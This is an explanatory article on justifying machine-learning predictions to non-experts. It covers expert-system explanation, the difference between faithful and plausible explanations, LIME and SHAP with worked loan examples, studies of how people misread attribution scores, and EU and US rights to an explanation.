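# Human-centric explanation of machine learning: justifying predictions in terms a non-expert understands

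## Explaining a model and justifying its prediction

Human-centric explanation is the area of machine learning research concerned with giving non-experts reasons for a computer's predictions. Banks, hospitals and courts use programs that learn from past cases to estimate whether a borrower will repay, a patient will survive or a defendant will offend again. A data scientist can examine such a program through its numbers, but loan officers, doctors and judges deciding whether to act on a single prediction need reasons in terms they already understand. Researchers have proposed several ways to give such reasons, and they disagree about how closely the reasons must follow what the program computed.

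### Classifiers, features and weights

Much of this work concerns classifiers, programs that assign each case to one of a fixed set of categories. A bank's classifier might sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse" using features, or input variables, such as income and the number of missed payments. The rule that connects the features to the category is learned from past cases rather than written by hand. *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence* (Weld and Bansal, 2018) describes the standard procedure. A developer gathers past cases with known outcomes, chooses a family of mathematical functions, and runs an algorithm that searches the family for the function with the fewest errors on one portion of the cases. The resulting function is the trained model, and the developer measures its accuracy on the cases held back.

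The simplest family is the linear model, a weighted sum of the features:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is a feature, each w is its learned weight, and b is a constant. Suppose a bank's model starts at −1, adds 0.5 for every 10,000 of income, and subtracts 0.8 for every missed payment, and the bank approves any score above zero. An applicant who earns 40,000 and has missed three payments scores −1 + 2 − 2.4 = −1.4, so the bank refuses the application. With only one missed payment, the score would be 0.2 and the bank would approve it.

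Anyone can redo the sum behind a linear model's prediction. Weld and Bansal call a model interpretable to the degree that a person can predict how changing a feature will change the output. Linear models do well by this definition, but they often predict poorly. On text, images and sound, which have millions of features, the interpretable models of 2018 performed much worse than deep neural networks, which combine features in ways no person can follow.

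For such models, researchers use post hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure explains a prediction after it is made. A program might change one entry at a time in a refused loan application, run the classifier again, and report that the missed payments led to the refusal. Many of these procedures give every feature an attribution score, a number for how much it moved the prediction up or down. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare most such methods to Newtonian physics, an approximation that works well for engineers unless they need high precision at very large or very small scales. An expert who knows where the approximation fails can use it safely, but a lay reader usually has no way of knowing and may mistake an explanation of one decision for an explanation of the whole model.

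### Two meanings of "why"

An applicant refused by a program may want to know how it reached that decision or why the decision is right. Biran and Cotton (2017) separate these two questions in their survey, *Explanation and justification in machine learning*. An explanation, in their narrow sense, describes how the model works. A justification shows why a reader should believe a prediction, in terms that reader understands, and need not describe how the model computes it.

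Explaining a model can be very different from justifying its prediction, as a medical model that Weld and Bansal discuss shows. Rich Caruana and colleagues trained it to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, using a type of model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and further terms for pairs of features. Doctors could look at every curve, and one showed that a history of asthma lowered the predicted risk. This explained the model correctly but was useless as a reason to believe a low-risk prediction, because physicians know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Caruana and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that asthma patients had typically received prompt, aggressive treatment for their lungs. Although the model scored well on its test cases, it would have badly underestimated the danger to an asthmatic without such care.

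The physicians could spot the fault from the curve only because they had background knowledge, meaning facts about the world that are not among the model's inputs but that a reader needs to see why an input matters. A patient looking at the same curve would have had no grounds for objecting.

Or Biran and Kathleen McKeown's 2017 paper *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* gave this line of work much of its vocabulary. In it, they argue that showing all of a program's workings no longer justifies its output. It could when the workings were steps that a person could follow and agree with. A trained model's workings are numerical and unintuitive, and a reader can go through all of them and be no closer to knowing whether to believe the result. Even the toy loan model has this problem. Its weight of −0.8 means that missed payments count against an applicant, but the reader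 has to know already why they should, and why by that much.

### The reasons missing from expert systems

This difficulty predates modern machine learning. From the 1970s onward, researchers built expert systems, which applied if-then rules written by hand from specialists' advice. The rules were in something close to English, but they still left out most of what a learner wanted to know.

MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections, is the best-documented case. A doctor could type WHY in reply to any of its questions. In a session that Clancey reproduces in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, the edited reprint of a 1983 article, the program asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", someone with weakened defences. The first WHY brings up a rule linking that question to immunosuppression. A second brings up a rule linking immunosuppression to steroid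 treatment, and a third a rule by which steroids, in a patient with bacterial meningitis, count as evidence for *E. coli* and certain other bacteria. There the chain stops. MYCIN could print the rules it was using and the goals they served, but it contained nothing about why steroids should point to those organisms. (They impair the immune response, which lets bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection.)

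William Clancey encountered the gap between explaining a model and justifying its prediction while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), Clancey recalls that he understood every word of the rule but could not see why it was correct. The drug settles in developing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN contained neither fact. The program prescribed correctly without them because the steps between age and prescription hardly vary from one child to the next, so the people who wrote the rule did not need to record those steps. Many physicians who followed such rules could not say why they were correct either, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they had evidently not been using them.

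Adding the reasons raises the problem of where to stop. One can ask how the drug binds to bone, then which molecules take part, and soon reach the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey proposes that an explanation satisfies readers when it reaches a concept they already have. They don't need to be told why black teeth are undesirable, for example. To test this idea, he wrote a program that restated the evidence in MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in a general story of infection: an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and produces symptoms. For a rule connecting alcoholism with one form of meningitis, the program printed that alcoholism allows organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs and leaves the patient susceptible to infection, but the reader had to supply the rest of the story.

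He also mentions a reason that was wrong but helpful. Teachers had long told medical students to think of bacteria as eating glucose, to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Biologists had since discredited this explanation, but it remained a good way to remember the rule.

In that article Clancey treats "explain" and "justify" as synonyms. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, distinguished describing what a program did from showing that it was reasonable according to the principles of the field. His analogy is a cook who can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. In informal trials in 1979, he had medical students and fellows use an existing program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to a poisonous one, and noted what they asked. Some wanted to know how the program calculated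 a figure, some did not understand one of its questions, and others wanted a justification. One person, for example, asked why the dose should be reduced temporarily. The reason was that surgery was approaching, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

The old program's only explanations were English translations of its own code. When a user asked why it needed the blood calcium level, the explanation was that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. A fuller report on the same check showed that the program had set the "factor of reduction" to 0.75. Other lines described the program's internal record-keeping, which meant nothing to a doctor.

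Swartout's remedy was to have a second program, XPLAIN, write the adviser and record how it did so. XPLAIN started from two stores of knowledge. One held textbook causal facts, such as that low potassium makes parts of the heart more likely to take over setting its rhythm, which can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The other held general principles of practice, such as that a doctor should give less of a drug if some finding in the patient makes the drug's harmful effect worse. XPLAIN compared this principle with the causal facts and identified low potassium and high calcium as such findings for digitalis. For each, it wrote an instruction to check for the finding and reduce the dose if the patient had it, and it stored the match between principle and facts alongside the code.

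When a user asked why the new adviser had asked for the potassium level, it therefore gave a medical reason. Low potassium and digitalis disturb the heart's rhythm in the same way, so the program lowers the dose when potassium is low. If the user then asked about calcium, the program gave a shorter answer that pointed out the parallel with potassium. These justifications also described the program accurately, because XPLAIN had used the same facts to write it.

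A trained model has no such record. Training sets its weights to minimise errors, and no person or program has to think of a medical or financial reason for any of them. Anyone who wants to justify the model's predictions has to find the background knowledge elsewhere and add it afterwards, and may add a reason that has little to do with the prediction. Even for hand-written rules, Clancey came to doubt his earlier view that the reasons behind them were fixed. In the 1993 notes he prefers to call these reasons design rationales, because people can produce any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as the circumstances of its use change.

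### What people expect of a reason

How much background to give, and which parts, depends on the reader. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to review how people explain things to each other. He complains that most researchers in explainable AI have relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, even though the people who best understand a model are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

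He finds that everyday explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened instead of another that they expected, even if they don't mention the alternative. His example is a program that identifies insects and their relatives from pictures. In his simple table, a spider differs from a beetle in its legs, eyes and wings, but someone who asks why the program labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle" may be satisfied to hear that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. This makes explaining easier because, as Miller and colleagues (2017) point out in *Explainable AI*, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, a complete answer to a contrastive question requires knowing only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of either. For the applicant with three missed payments, "you would have got the loan with one" is such an answer.

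People also pick one or two causes from a very large number and treat those as the explanation. Molnar's textbook chapter *Human-friendly Explanations*, which turns Miller's findings into advice for practitioners, recommends giving one to three reasons and favouring whatever is abnormal about the case. If an expensive house unusually has two balconies, they may be the best explanation of its price even if an attribution method attributes just as much of the price to its size. The chapter makes an exception for people who are debugging a model or are legally required to state every factor, because they need the full list of causes.

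Miller adds that explanation is social, because the explainer fits it to what the listener seems to believe already, much as XPLAIN shortened its second answer. He also finds that causes help people more than probabilities do. A statistical regularity does not satisfy them unless they are also told why it holds. This matters for trained models, which mostly provide regularities.

*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), by Jonathan Herlocker and colleagues, had already suggested that more detail can make a justification less persuasive. The researchers showed users different justifications for recommending a film and asked how likely they would be to see it. Simple justifications, such as a bar chart of the ratings given by people with similar tastes, scored well. Some of the complex ones scored lower than no justification at all. However, the scores measured how appealing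 each justification made the film, and a justification can make someone want to see a film they end up disliking.

### Faithful and plausible

The same preferences that make an explanation easy to accept can make it inaccurate. An explanation that names only two of fifty causes is incomplete. People also tend to discount explanations that conflict with what they already believe, so the one they accept most readily may leave out the model's unexpected behavior. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which earlier authors had often conflated. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what determined the model's prediction, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful.

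Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation mentions the defendant's earlier convictions but the forecast in fact depended on home address, the judge would find the explanation sensible and have no reason to question a forecast that ought to be thrown out. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since the explanation's accuracy carries legal consequences. A text generator trained on reasons that people wrote can easily produce such an explanation, because it learns to imitate those reasons and nothing in that training ties its sentences to the model's computation.

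They ask for ways to tell when an explanation is faithful enough for its use. They do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so loses information.

A justification may leave out how the model computed its prediction, and to the extent that it does, faithfulness does not apply to it. In practice, most justifications contain claims about both the model and the world, as in "The bank's model refused you because of your missed payments, and people who miss payments often default." If the model actually refused the applicant because of their income, the first half is false, even if the second half is true.

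## What a list of attribution scores leaves out

When a lender writes "the model refused you because of your missed payments", the usual evidence for such a claim about the model is a list of attribution scores. Most of these lists come from LIME and SHAP, two post hoc methods that can explain a prediction from any model. A specialist can check the numbers, but someone deciding whether to believe the prediction also needs information that the list doesn't contain.

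### How LIME and SHAP work

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which learns a simple model that imitates the original one around a single prediction. LIME generates many variations of the input, runs the original model on each, and fits a short weighted sum to the results, giving the variations closest to the input the most influence. It varies a text by deleting words and an image by blurring out patches. The weights in the fitted sum are the explanation.

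Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all present a prediction as a sum with one number per feature. They asked which numbers the sum ought to contain, and took their answer from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had worked out a fair way to divide winnings among players who cooperate. In SHAP the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. The score of feature i is

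φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and S is any group of features without i. The sum runs over all such groups, including the empty one. v(S) is the average prediction for people who share this person's values on the features in S. The second bracket is therefore how much the expected prediction changes when someone who knows only the features in S also learns feature i.

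That change can depend on which features one already knows, so SHAP averages it over every possible order of learning them. The first bracket gives the weights for this average. Five features, for example, have 120 possible orders. Feature i comes first in 24 of them, so the empty group gets a weight of 24/120, or one fifth.

A model with two features shows why the order matters. Suppose it outputs a risk of 4 for applicants who have both high debt and a new job, and 0 for everyone else. Half of all applicants have high debt, half have a new job, and the two are unrelated, so the average risk is 1. For an applicant with both, learning about the debt first raises the expected risk from 1 to 2, and then learning about the job raises it to 4. In the opposite order, the job adds 1 and the debt adds 2. SHAP gives each feature the average of its two contributions, 1.5, so the average risk of 1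 plus the two scores equals the model's output of 4.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores has three properties they considered desirable. First, the scores and the average prediction add up exactly to the actual prediction. Second, a feature that is missing from the input scores zero. Third, if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of features, its score does not fall. LIME with its usual settings can violate the first or third property.

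The proof does not specify how to compute v(S). *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the scores are unique only once that choice is made, and that the choice affects the result. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) using people who resemble the applicant on the known features. To save computation, programs often treat the features as independent and fill in the unknown ones with values from anyone in the data. If people with high debts also tend to apply to many lenders, the two methods can give the same applicant different scores.

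### One applicant, two comparisons

Consider a linear model that predicts loan default from five features. It predicts default if the total is above zero, so here, unlike in the earlier loan example, a high total counts against the applicant. For a linear model with independent features, the order of learning makes no difference, and the SHAP formula shrinks to

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ)

The table applies the formula to one applicant. Its last column uses the same formula but compares her with an imaginary person who has zero for every feature.

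| Feature | Weight | This applicant | Average applicant | SHAP score | Score against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +0.6 | +1.2 |
| Years in job | −0.2 | 1 | 6 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 | +1.05 | +1.5 |
| Months of savings | −0.1 | 8 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| Sum of scores | | | | +1.75 | +1.7 |
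| Baseline | | | | −0.05 | 0 |
| Prediction | | | | 1.7 | 1.7 |

SHAP's baseline is the prediction for the average applicant, −0.05, which is just on the repayment side. Adding the five scores gives 1.7, so the model predicts default.

The score for years in job is +1.0, one of the two scores that most raise the applicant's predicted risk of default. Yet the weight is negative, so each additional year in a job lowers the predicted risk. The score is positive because she has been in her job for five years less than the average. Compared with someone who has just started a job, her one year would score −0.2, slightly in her favour. Compared with other people who have one year, it would score 0. All three scores are correct, but they mean little to her unless she knows which comparison the lender made. She might otherwise take +1.0 to mean that staying in her job will hurt her chances, when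 it would improve them.

The scores are also a poor guide to what would change the outcome. Credit inquiries have the highest score, but with no inquiries her total would still be 0.2 and the model would still predict default. Either more than 25 months of savings or more than nine and a half years in the job would reverse the refusal with nothing else changed, though she might think savings irrelevant because they already count in her favour.

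### What the numbers do not cover

SHAP scores account for the whole difference between this prediction and the average one. For a model like this, anyone with the weights and the averages can recompute them in a minute. A complete list also includes the features that a lender might prefer not to mention. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the judge, a sound list of scores would have shown that the forecast depended on the defendant's address. A developer who knows the data and is looking for a fault may need only these scores.

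The applicant does not know what the terms in the data mean, and the score of +1.05 does not explain them. She may not know that a credit inquiry is a lender's request to see her credit record, or whether "recent" means the past six months or the past two years.

Even if she knows what an inquiry is, she may not see why inquiries count against her. One possible reason is that people running out of money often apply to several lenders in a short time. But somebody comparing mortgage offers may also collect five inquiries, and the model would give that person the same +1.05. She needs background knowledge to judge whether the feature matters in her case, just as Clancey needed it for the tetracycline rule.

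People also notice what is absent. Most would expect someone predicted to default to have missed some payments, but this applicant has missed none. That is perhaps the most surprising fact about her case, yet its score is only −0.4, the smallest of the five, so a chart of the top three features would omit it. Biran and McKeown's method, by contrast, gives missing evidence its own category. A fact for which the model has no feature, such as a relative's offer to guarantee the loan, gets no score.

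The scores also don't separate causes from signs. A model learns to use whatever correlates with default in its training data, whether or not it causes default. If the applicant stopped asking lenders for quotes, her inquiries and her predicted risk would fall, but she would be no better able to repay. In the pneumonia model, asthma's score would have described the model accurately, but a patient who read it as cause and effect would have concluded that asthma protects the lungs.

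Finally, the scores don't show whether the prediction is correct. They add up to 1.7 whether the applicant would have defaulted or repaid every instalment.

### How people read the scores

Even data scientists misread attribution scores. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave eleven data scientists at a large technology company census records, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year, and a tool for explaining the model. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a tool that displays models built, like the pneumonia model, from a separate curve for each feature. The researchers had tampered with the data, for instance by changing the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions jump at that age.

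Only four of the eleven participants noticed anything odd about age. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were interested in, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user ran a separate check on age and concluded that nothing was wrong because it showed the same pattern, but both results reflected a fault in the data.

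Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and others who worked with machine learning, asking them to describe the score axis on a chart explaining one prediction. Only 5.6% described it accurately and another 16.4% did so in part, while 23.4% merely repeated the label. The remaining 54.6% did not understand it, and often mistook the scores for the model's predictions or the correct answers. These figures combine users of both tools, so they do not measure SHAP alone, but in a separate set of questions SHAP users read their charts less accurately than users of the other tool did.

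The researchers showed about half the participants charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants found the explanations about as reasonable as other participants found the genuine ones, though they had less confidence in the model. All participants had access to a tutorial. Loan officers and patients usually have less statistical training than these participants, and *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that SHAP's output requires statistical knowledge its intended readers typically lack.

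Readers may still like the charts. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews with twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that predicts when a patient's heart failure is about to worsen. Each interviewee saw one patient's predicted risk, based on seven blood measurements, with three explanations: a SHAP bar chart, a table of changes to the measurements that would have lowered the risk, and a short rule naming two measurements.

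Twelve of the fifteen ranked SHAP first, and many praised the bars and colours for giving a quick overview. But seven were unclear at some point about what the SHAP values meant, and one cardiologist said they did not know what a SHAP value was. A brief explanation from the interviewers cleared up the confusion over labels and units, so some of the difficulty may be easy to fix. However, the study recorded opinions about a single patient's chart, and the interviewers introduced each explanation before asking about it. The study did not test whether anyone could read another chart correctly or would treat a patient better because of it.

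The staff's requests are more informative than their rankings. One nurse wanted the normal range for each measurement. A cardiologist wanted to see how values had changed over time, because a steep rise can matter more than a single reading. Both wanted a comparison that SHAP doesn't make. SHAP normally compares a patient with the average case in the data, and in 95 of this model's 173 records the patient's heart failure had already worsened. A doctor's normal range describes healthy people. A bar could therefore show a measurement lowering the predicted risk, compared with this group, even though a doctor would call the value abnormal.

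### What one can infer from a score

Labels and training help a reader understand what a score is, but they don't make it suitable for questions it wasn't designed to answer, as *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows mathematically. One such question is whether raising a feature a little would raise or lower the prediction. An applicant who hopes to improve her chances needs to know this, and so does a doctor who wonders whether a model is reacting to a watermark on an X-ray.

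The theorems concern methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another common method, have both properties.

For such methods, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat random guessing, provided that the model could be any member of a sufficiently flexible family. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough. Formally, take any test that uses the scores to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the applicant, such as "rising" and "falling". Let its sensitivity be the rate at which it detects falling models and its specificity the rate at which it correctly passes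 rising ones, each measured on the model where it does worst. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both rates, and no test based on the scores can improve on one without losing at least as much on the other.

A model with a single feature shows how this happens. Suppose it predicts risk from years in job alone, and its prediction is 2 for this applicant and 1 on average over everyone. Her score has to be 2 − 1 = 1. The predicted risk might fall steadily from the first year onwards, or it might climb until the third year and then fall. Her score is the same in both cases as long as the average stays at 1, even though another year in the job would lower her predicted risk in the first case and raise it in the second. The general proof uses the same idea, because one can keep a model unchanged near the applicant and change it elsewhere to give her any score.

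Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at typical models, because a worst-case result might not matter much in practice. They proved that, for a family of simple curves, the score's sign is the opposite of the curve's actual direction between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight standard datasets, moved features up and down by as much as a tenth of their range, and compared the results with the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. On simple tables of data, LIME and methods based on the model's local slope could do better, but on images every method was close to chance.

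If a model is linear, a reader who knows the average of each feature can recover the weights from the scores. In the loan model, dividing the score of +1.0 by the difference of −5 years from the average gives the weight, −0.2. This works only because a linear model applies the same weight at every value of a feature.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) identifies a different limit. It proves that standard attributions can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and it proposes scoring groups of features together instead. Despite both results, SHAP scores are still correct in that they divide up the difference from the average exactly as the formula requires. Problems arise when people use them to predict what the model would do with a different input. To answer that question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, many times if necessary.

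### Showing that a decision was wrong

An applicant who believes she would repay the loan wants grounds for an appeal, not advice on how to change her circumstances. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) argue in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the popular explanation methods cannot give her sufficient grounds, even if she reads the explanations correctly and her common sense is sound.

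Freiesleben and colleagues discuss a LIME explanation of a refused loan in which asking for a larger loan makes approval more likely. They show that this result, though it seems absurd, does little to discredit the refusal. If larger loans are harder to repay, and if LIME's simple model fits the original closely enough, then the original model's estimate of the probability of repayment must be wrong for some applicant similar to this one. But the estimate may be right for this applicant, and correcting the error may not turn any refusal into an approval. Nearly every model makes errors somewhere, so a bank could accept the argument and still refuse the loan.

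Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about two other methods. One gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, and the other, called Anchors, gives a rule that is enough to settle the decision for similar cases. Both can show that some nearby decision is wrong, but not necessarily the applicant's. Their proofs do not cover SHAP, and they discuss a variant of it only in a footnote, where they judge it even less suitable because it relies on predictions for people very unlike the applicant. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' findings.

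They propose three kinds of evidence that would justify overturning a decision. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Training involves arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that start the process, so a bank could have ended up with any of many models that perform about equally well. If it trains 100 of them, and 40 would approve the applicant while 60 would reject her, then at least 40 are wrong, whatever the correct answer is for someone with her features. The bank then has to explain why it trusts the one it happened to choose.

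Wrong data can be just as strong a reason. Suppose the applicant has been in her job for ten years, but the bank's file restarted the count when her employer changed its name. With the correct figure, her total falls from 1.7 to −0.1 and the model predicts repayment. Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see the data held on them and try other values in the model. A SHAP chart that printed "years in job: 1" might also alert her to the mistake, but only because it shows the value as well as the score.

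The last kind of evidence is a relevant fact that was missing from the model's input. If a program flags a student for cheating, the student can produce early drafts and handwritten notes. The flag may have been justified by the answers alone, but a decision that ignores the drafts is now hard to defend.

Lenders would have to pay to train extra models and read submissions, and open access might expose trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest decisions is effectively meaningless without such evidence, and that a firm unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. Their argument works best when both sides want the correct answer, as when a bank wants to lend to someone who will repay. They leave open what should happen when the two sides' interests conflict.

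### What the law requires

Courts have had to decide what counts as an adequate explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman, identified in court papers as CK, a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment from another company, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

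Dun & Bradstreet had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her equal weight, and it claimed that a trade secret protected anything more. The information it sent her also suggested that her credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the Vienna city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK challenged that decision in court. A court-appointed expert wanted Dun & Bradstreet to hand over CK's data, the mathematical formula, and the value it had assigned to her on each factor. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR requires.

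The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data in a fully automated decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining this. The Court reasoned that people who do not understand why a decision went against them cannot properly state their case or challenge it.

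A company that claims that material is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests. Austria's rule, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

The Vienna court had asked whether CK was entitled to know how much each input influenced her rating, which is roughly what SHAP calculates. The Court of Justice answered with its general standard and did not rule on such scores. A SHAP list would at least identify the data used, but "+1.0" for years in job, with no mention of the average applicant, would be hard to defend as intelligible. The words "actually applied" also seem to exclude a plausible justification that doesn't reflect how the system produced the rating.

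The Court suggested that one acceptable explanation would be to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The loan applicant might hear that 26 months of savings would have been enough. This is easier to understand than a score and gives her something to aim for, but it is less useful for an appeal. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) warns that such statements are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. A sentence about savings would not reveal, for example, that the bank had her years of employment wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already entitle people to more, including their own data and the chance to try other values, but the judgment does not go that far.

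Two newer EU laws extend the right beyond fully automated decisions. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for a clear explanation and a human review whenever their credit assessment involves automated processing. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the directive's wording resembles the GDPR's, so the GDPR is an important guide to what a lender must explain.

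Article 86 of the AI Act covers credit and other uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring. If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly harms someone, they can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems. Because Article 86 covers only decisions based on those systems, a delay could also affect when people can use it in practice.

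The United States has no general right to an explanation, but the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its accompanying Regulation B require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the federal consumer finance regulator said in 2022 and 2023 that a lender could not avoid this duty by claiming its model was too complex to explain. The regulator withdrew that guidance in May 2025, but the duty remains. The American rule covers only the reasons for the refusal, whereas European law requires an explanation of how the company used a person's data.

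A lender could pick those reasons by taking the features with the highest attribution scores. For the applicant in the table, a comparison with the average would give "too many recent credit inquiries" and "too little time in current job". A comparison with zero would give her inquiries and her debts as the reasons, and her time in the job would count in her favour.

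## Sorting inputs into evidence for and against, with definitions from Wikipedia

*Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions* (Biran and McKeown, 2017) presents a method that compares each feature's contribution with what is usual for the predicted class and gives the feature a named role, such as "missing evidence". The method can therefore mention the absence of payment problems in the loan applicant's record, which a chart of the highest attribution scores would leave out. It writes the roles out as sentences and adds definitions from Wikipedia.

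### Effect and importance

The method works on linear models. For each feature it calculates two numbers:

effect = wᵢ × xᵢ

importance = wᵢ × (average of xᵢ in the predicted class)

A feature's effect is its part of the weighted sum, so for the loan applicant it equals the score measured against zero, not the SHAP score. Its importance is the effect expected for a typical member of the class. If past defaulters missed two payments on average and each missed payment adds 0.8, missed payments have an importance of 1.6 for a prediction of default.

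The program next reduces both numbers to three levels: high positive, low and high negative. Among the features with positive importance, it finds the smallest group that holds more than 75% of their total importance. The boundary between high and low lies halfway between the lowest importance inside this group and the highest outside it. The program sets a boundary for negative importance in the same way and uses the same boundaries for effects. Biran and McKeown used 75% in their experiment, but developers can change it.

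Suppose defaulters in the bank's data averaged two missed payments, a debt-to-income ratio of 0.5, three years in their job, two recent credit inquiries and one month of savings. The positive importances are then 1.6, 1.0 and 0.6. Missed payments and debt account for 81% of the total, so the boundary lies halfway between 1.0 and 0.6, at 0.8. On the negative side, years in the job account for 0.6 of the 0.7 total, which puts the boundary at −0.35.

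| Feature | Importance | Effect | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 1.6 (high) | 0 (low) | Missing evidence |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 1.0 (high) | 1.2 (high) | Normal evidence |
| Recent credit inquiries | 0.6 (low) | 1.5 (high) | Exceptional evidence |
| Years in job | −0.6 (high negative) | −0.2 (low) | Missing counter-evidence |
| Months of savings | −0.1 (low) | −0.8 (high negative) | Exceptional counter-evidence |

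### The eight roles

Three levels of importance and three of effect give nine combinations. The program leaves out features that are low on both and gives the rest one of eight roles:

| | High positive effect | Low effect | High negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High positive importance** | Normal evidence | Missing evidence | Contrarian counter-evidence |
| **Low importance** | Exceptional evidence | Negligible | Exceptional counter-evidence |
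| **High negative importance** | Contrarian evidence | Missing counter-evidence | Normal counter-evidence |

Normal evidence is what one would expect in a case of this kind, like a defaulter's high debts. Exceptional evidence comes from a feature that usually matters little but has an unusually large value here, like the applicant's five inquiries. Evidence is missing when a feature that usually supports the prediction hardly does so here. Biran and McKeown believed that no earlier work on explaining predictions had considered missing evidence.

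A feature has a contrarian role when it pushes in the opposite direction from usual, which can happen only if its value can be negative. For example, a bank might record how much a customer's savings changed over the past year. If defaulters' savings typically fell and an applicant's rose sharply, the change would be contrarian counter-evidence to a prediction of default.

A role shows readers what is unusual but not what to conclude from it. Biran and McKeown note that a reader could take exceptional evidence as a sign that the prediction is dubious, or as a rare but solid cause. Missing evidence is just as ambiguous. The absence of missed payments might mean that the model is wrong about this applicant, or that the other evidence against her is strong enough to produce the prediction without it. A reader has to know about lending to choose between these interpretations.

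The boundaries can also make small differences look large. At one year in the job, the applicant's effect is −0.2, and the program reports that the usual evidence against default is missing. At two years, the effect would be −0.4, past the boundary of −0.35, and the program would report normal evidence against default, even though the total would fall only from 1.7 to 1.5.

Because effects are measured from zero, the roles also depend on how the bank records its data. Suppose it replaced "years in job" with "years short of ten", gave this feature a weight of +0.2, and started the sum at −2. Every prediction would stay the same, and so would the applicant's SHAP scores, which measure distance from the average. But the feature's effect for her would become +1.8 and its importance 1.4, so her short time in the job would change from missing counter-evidence to normal evidence.

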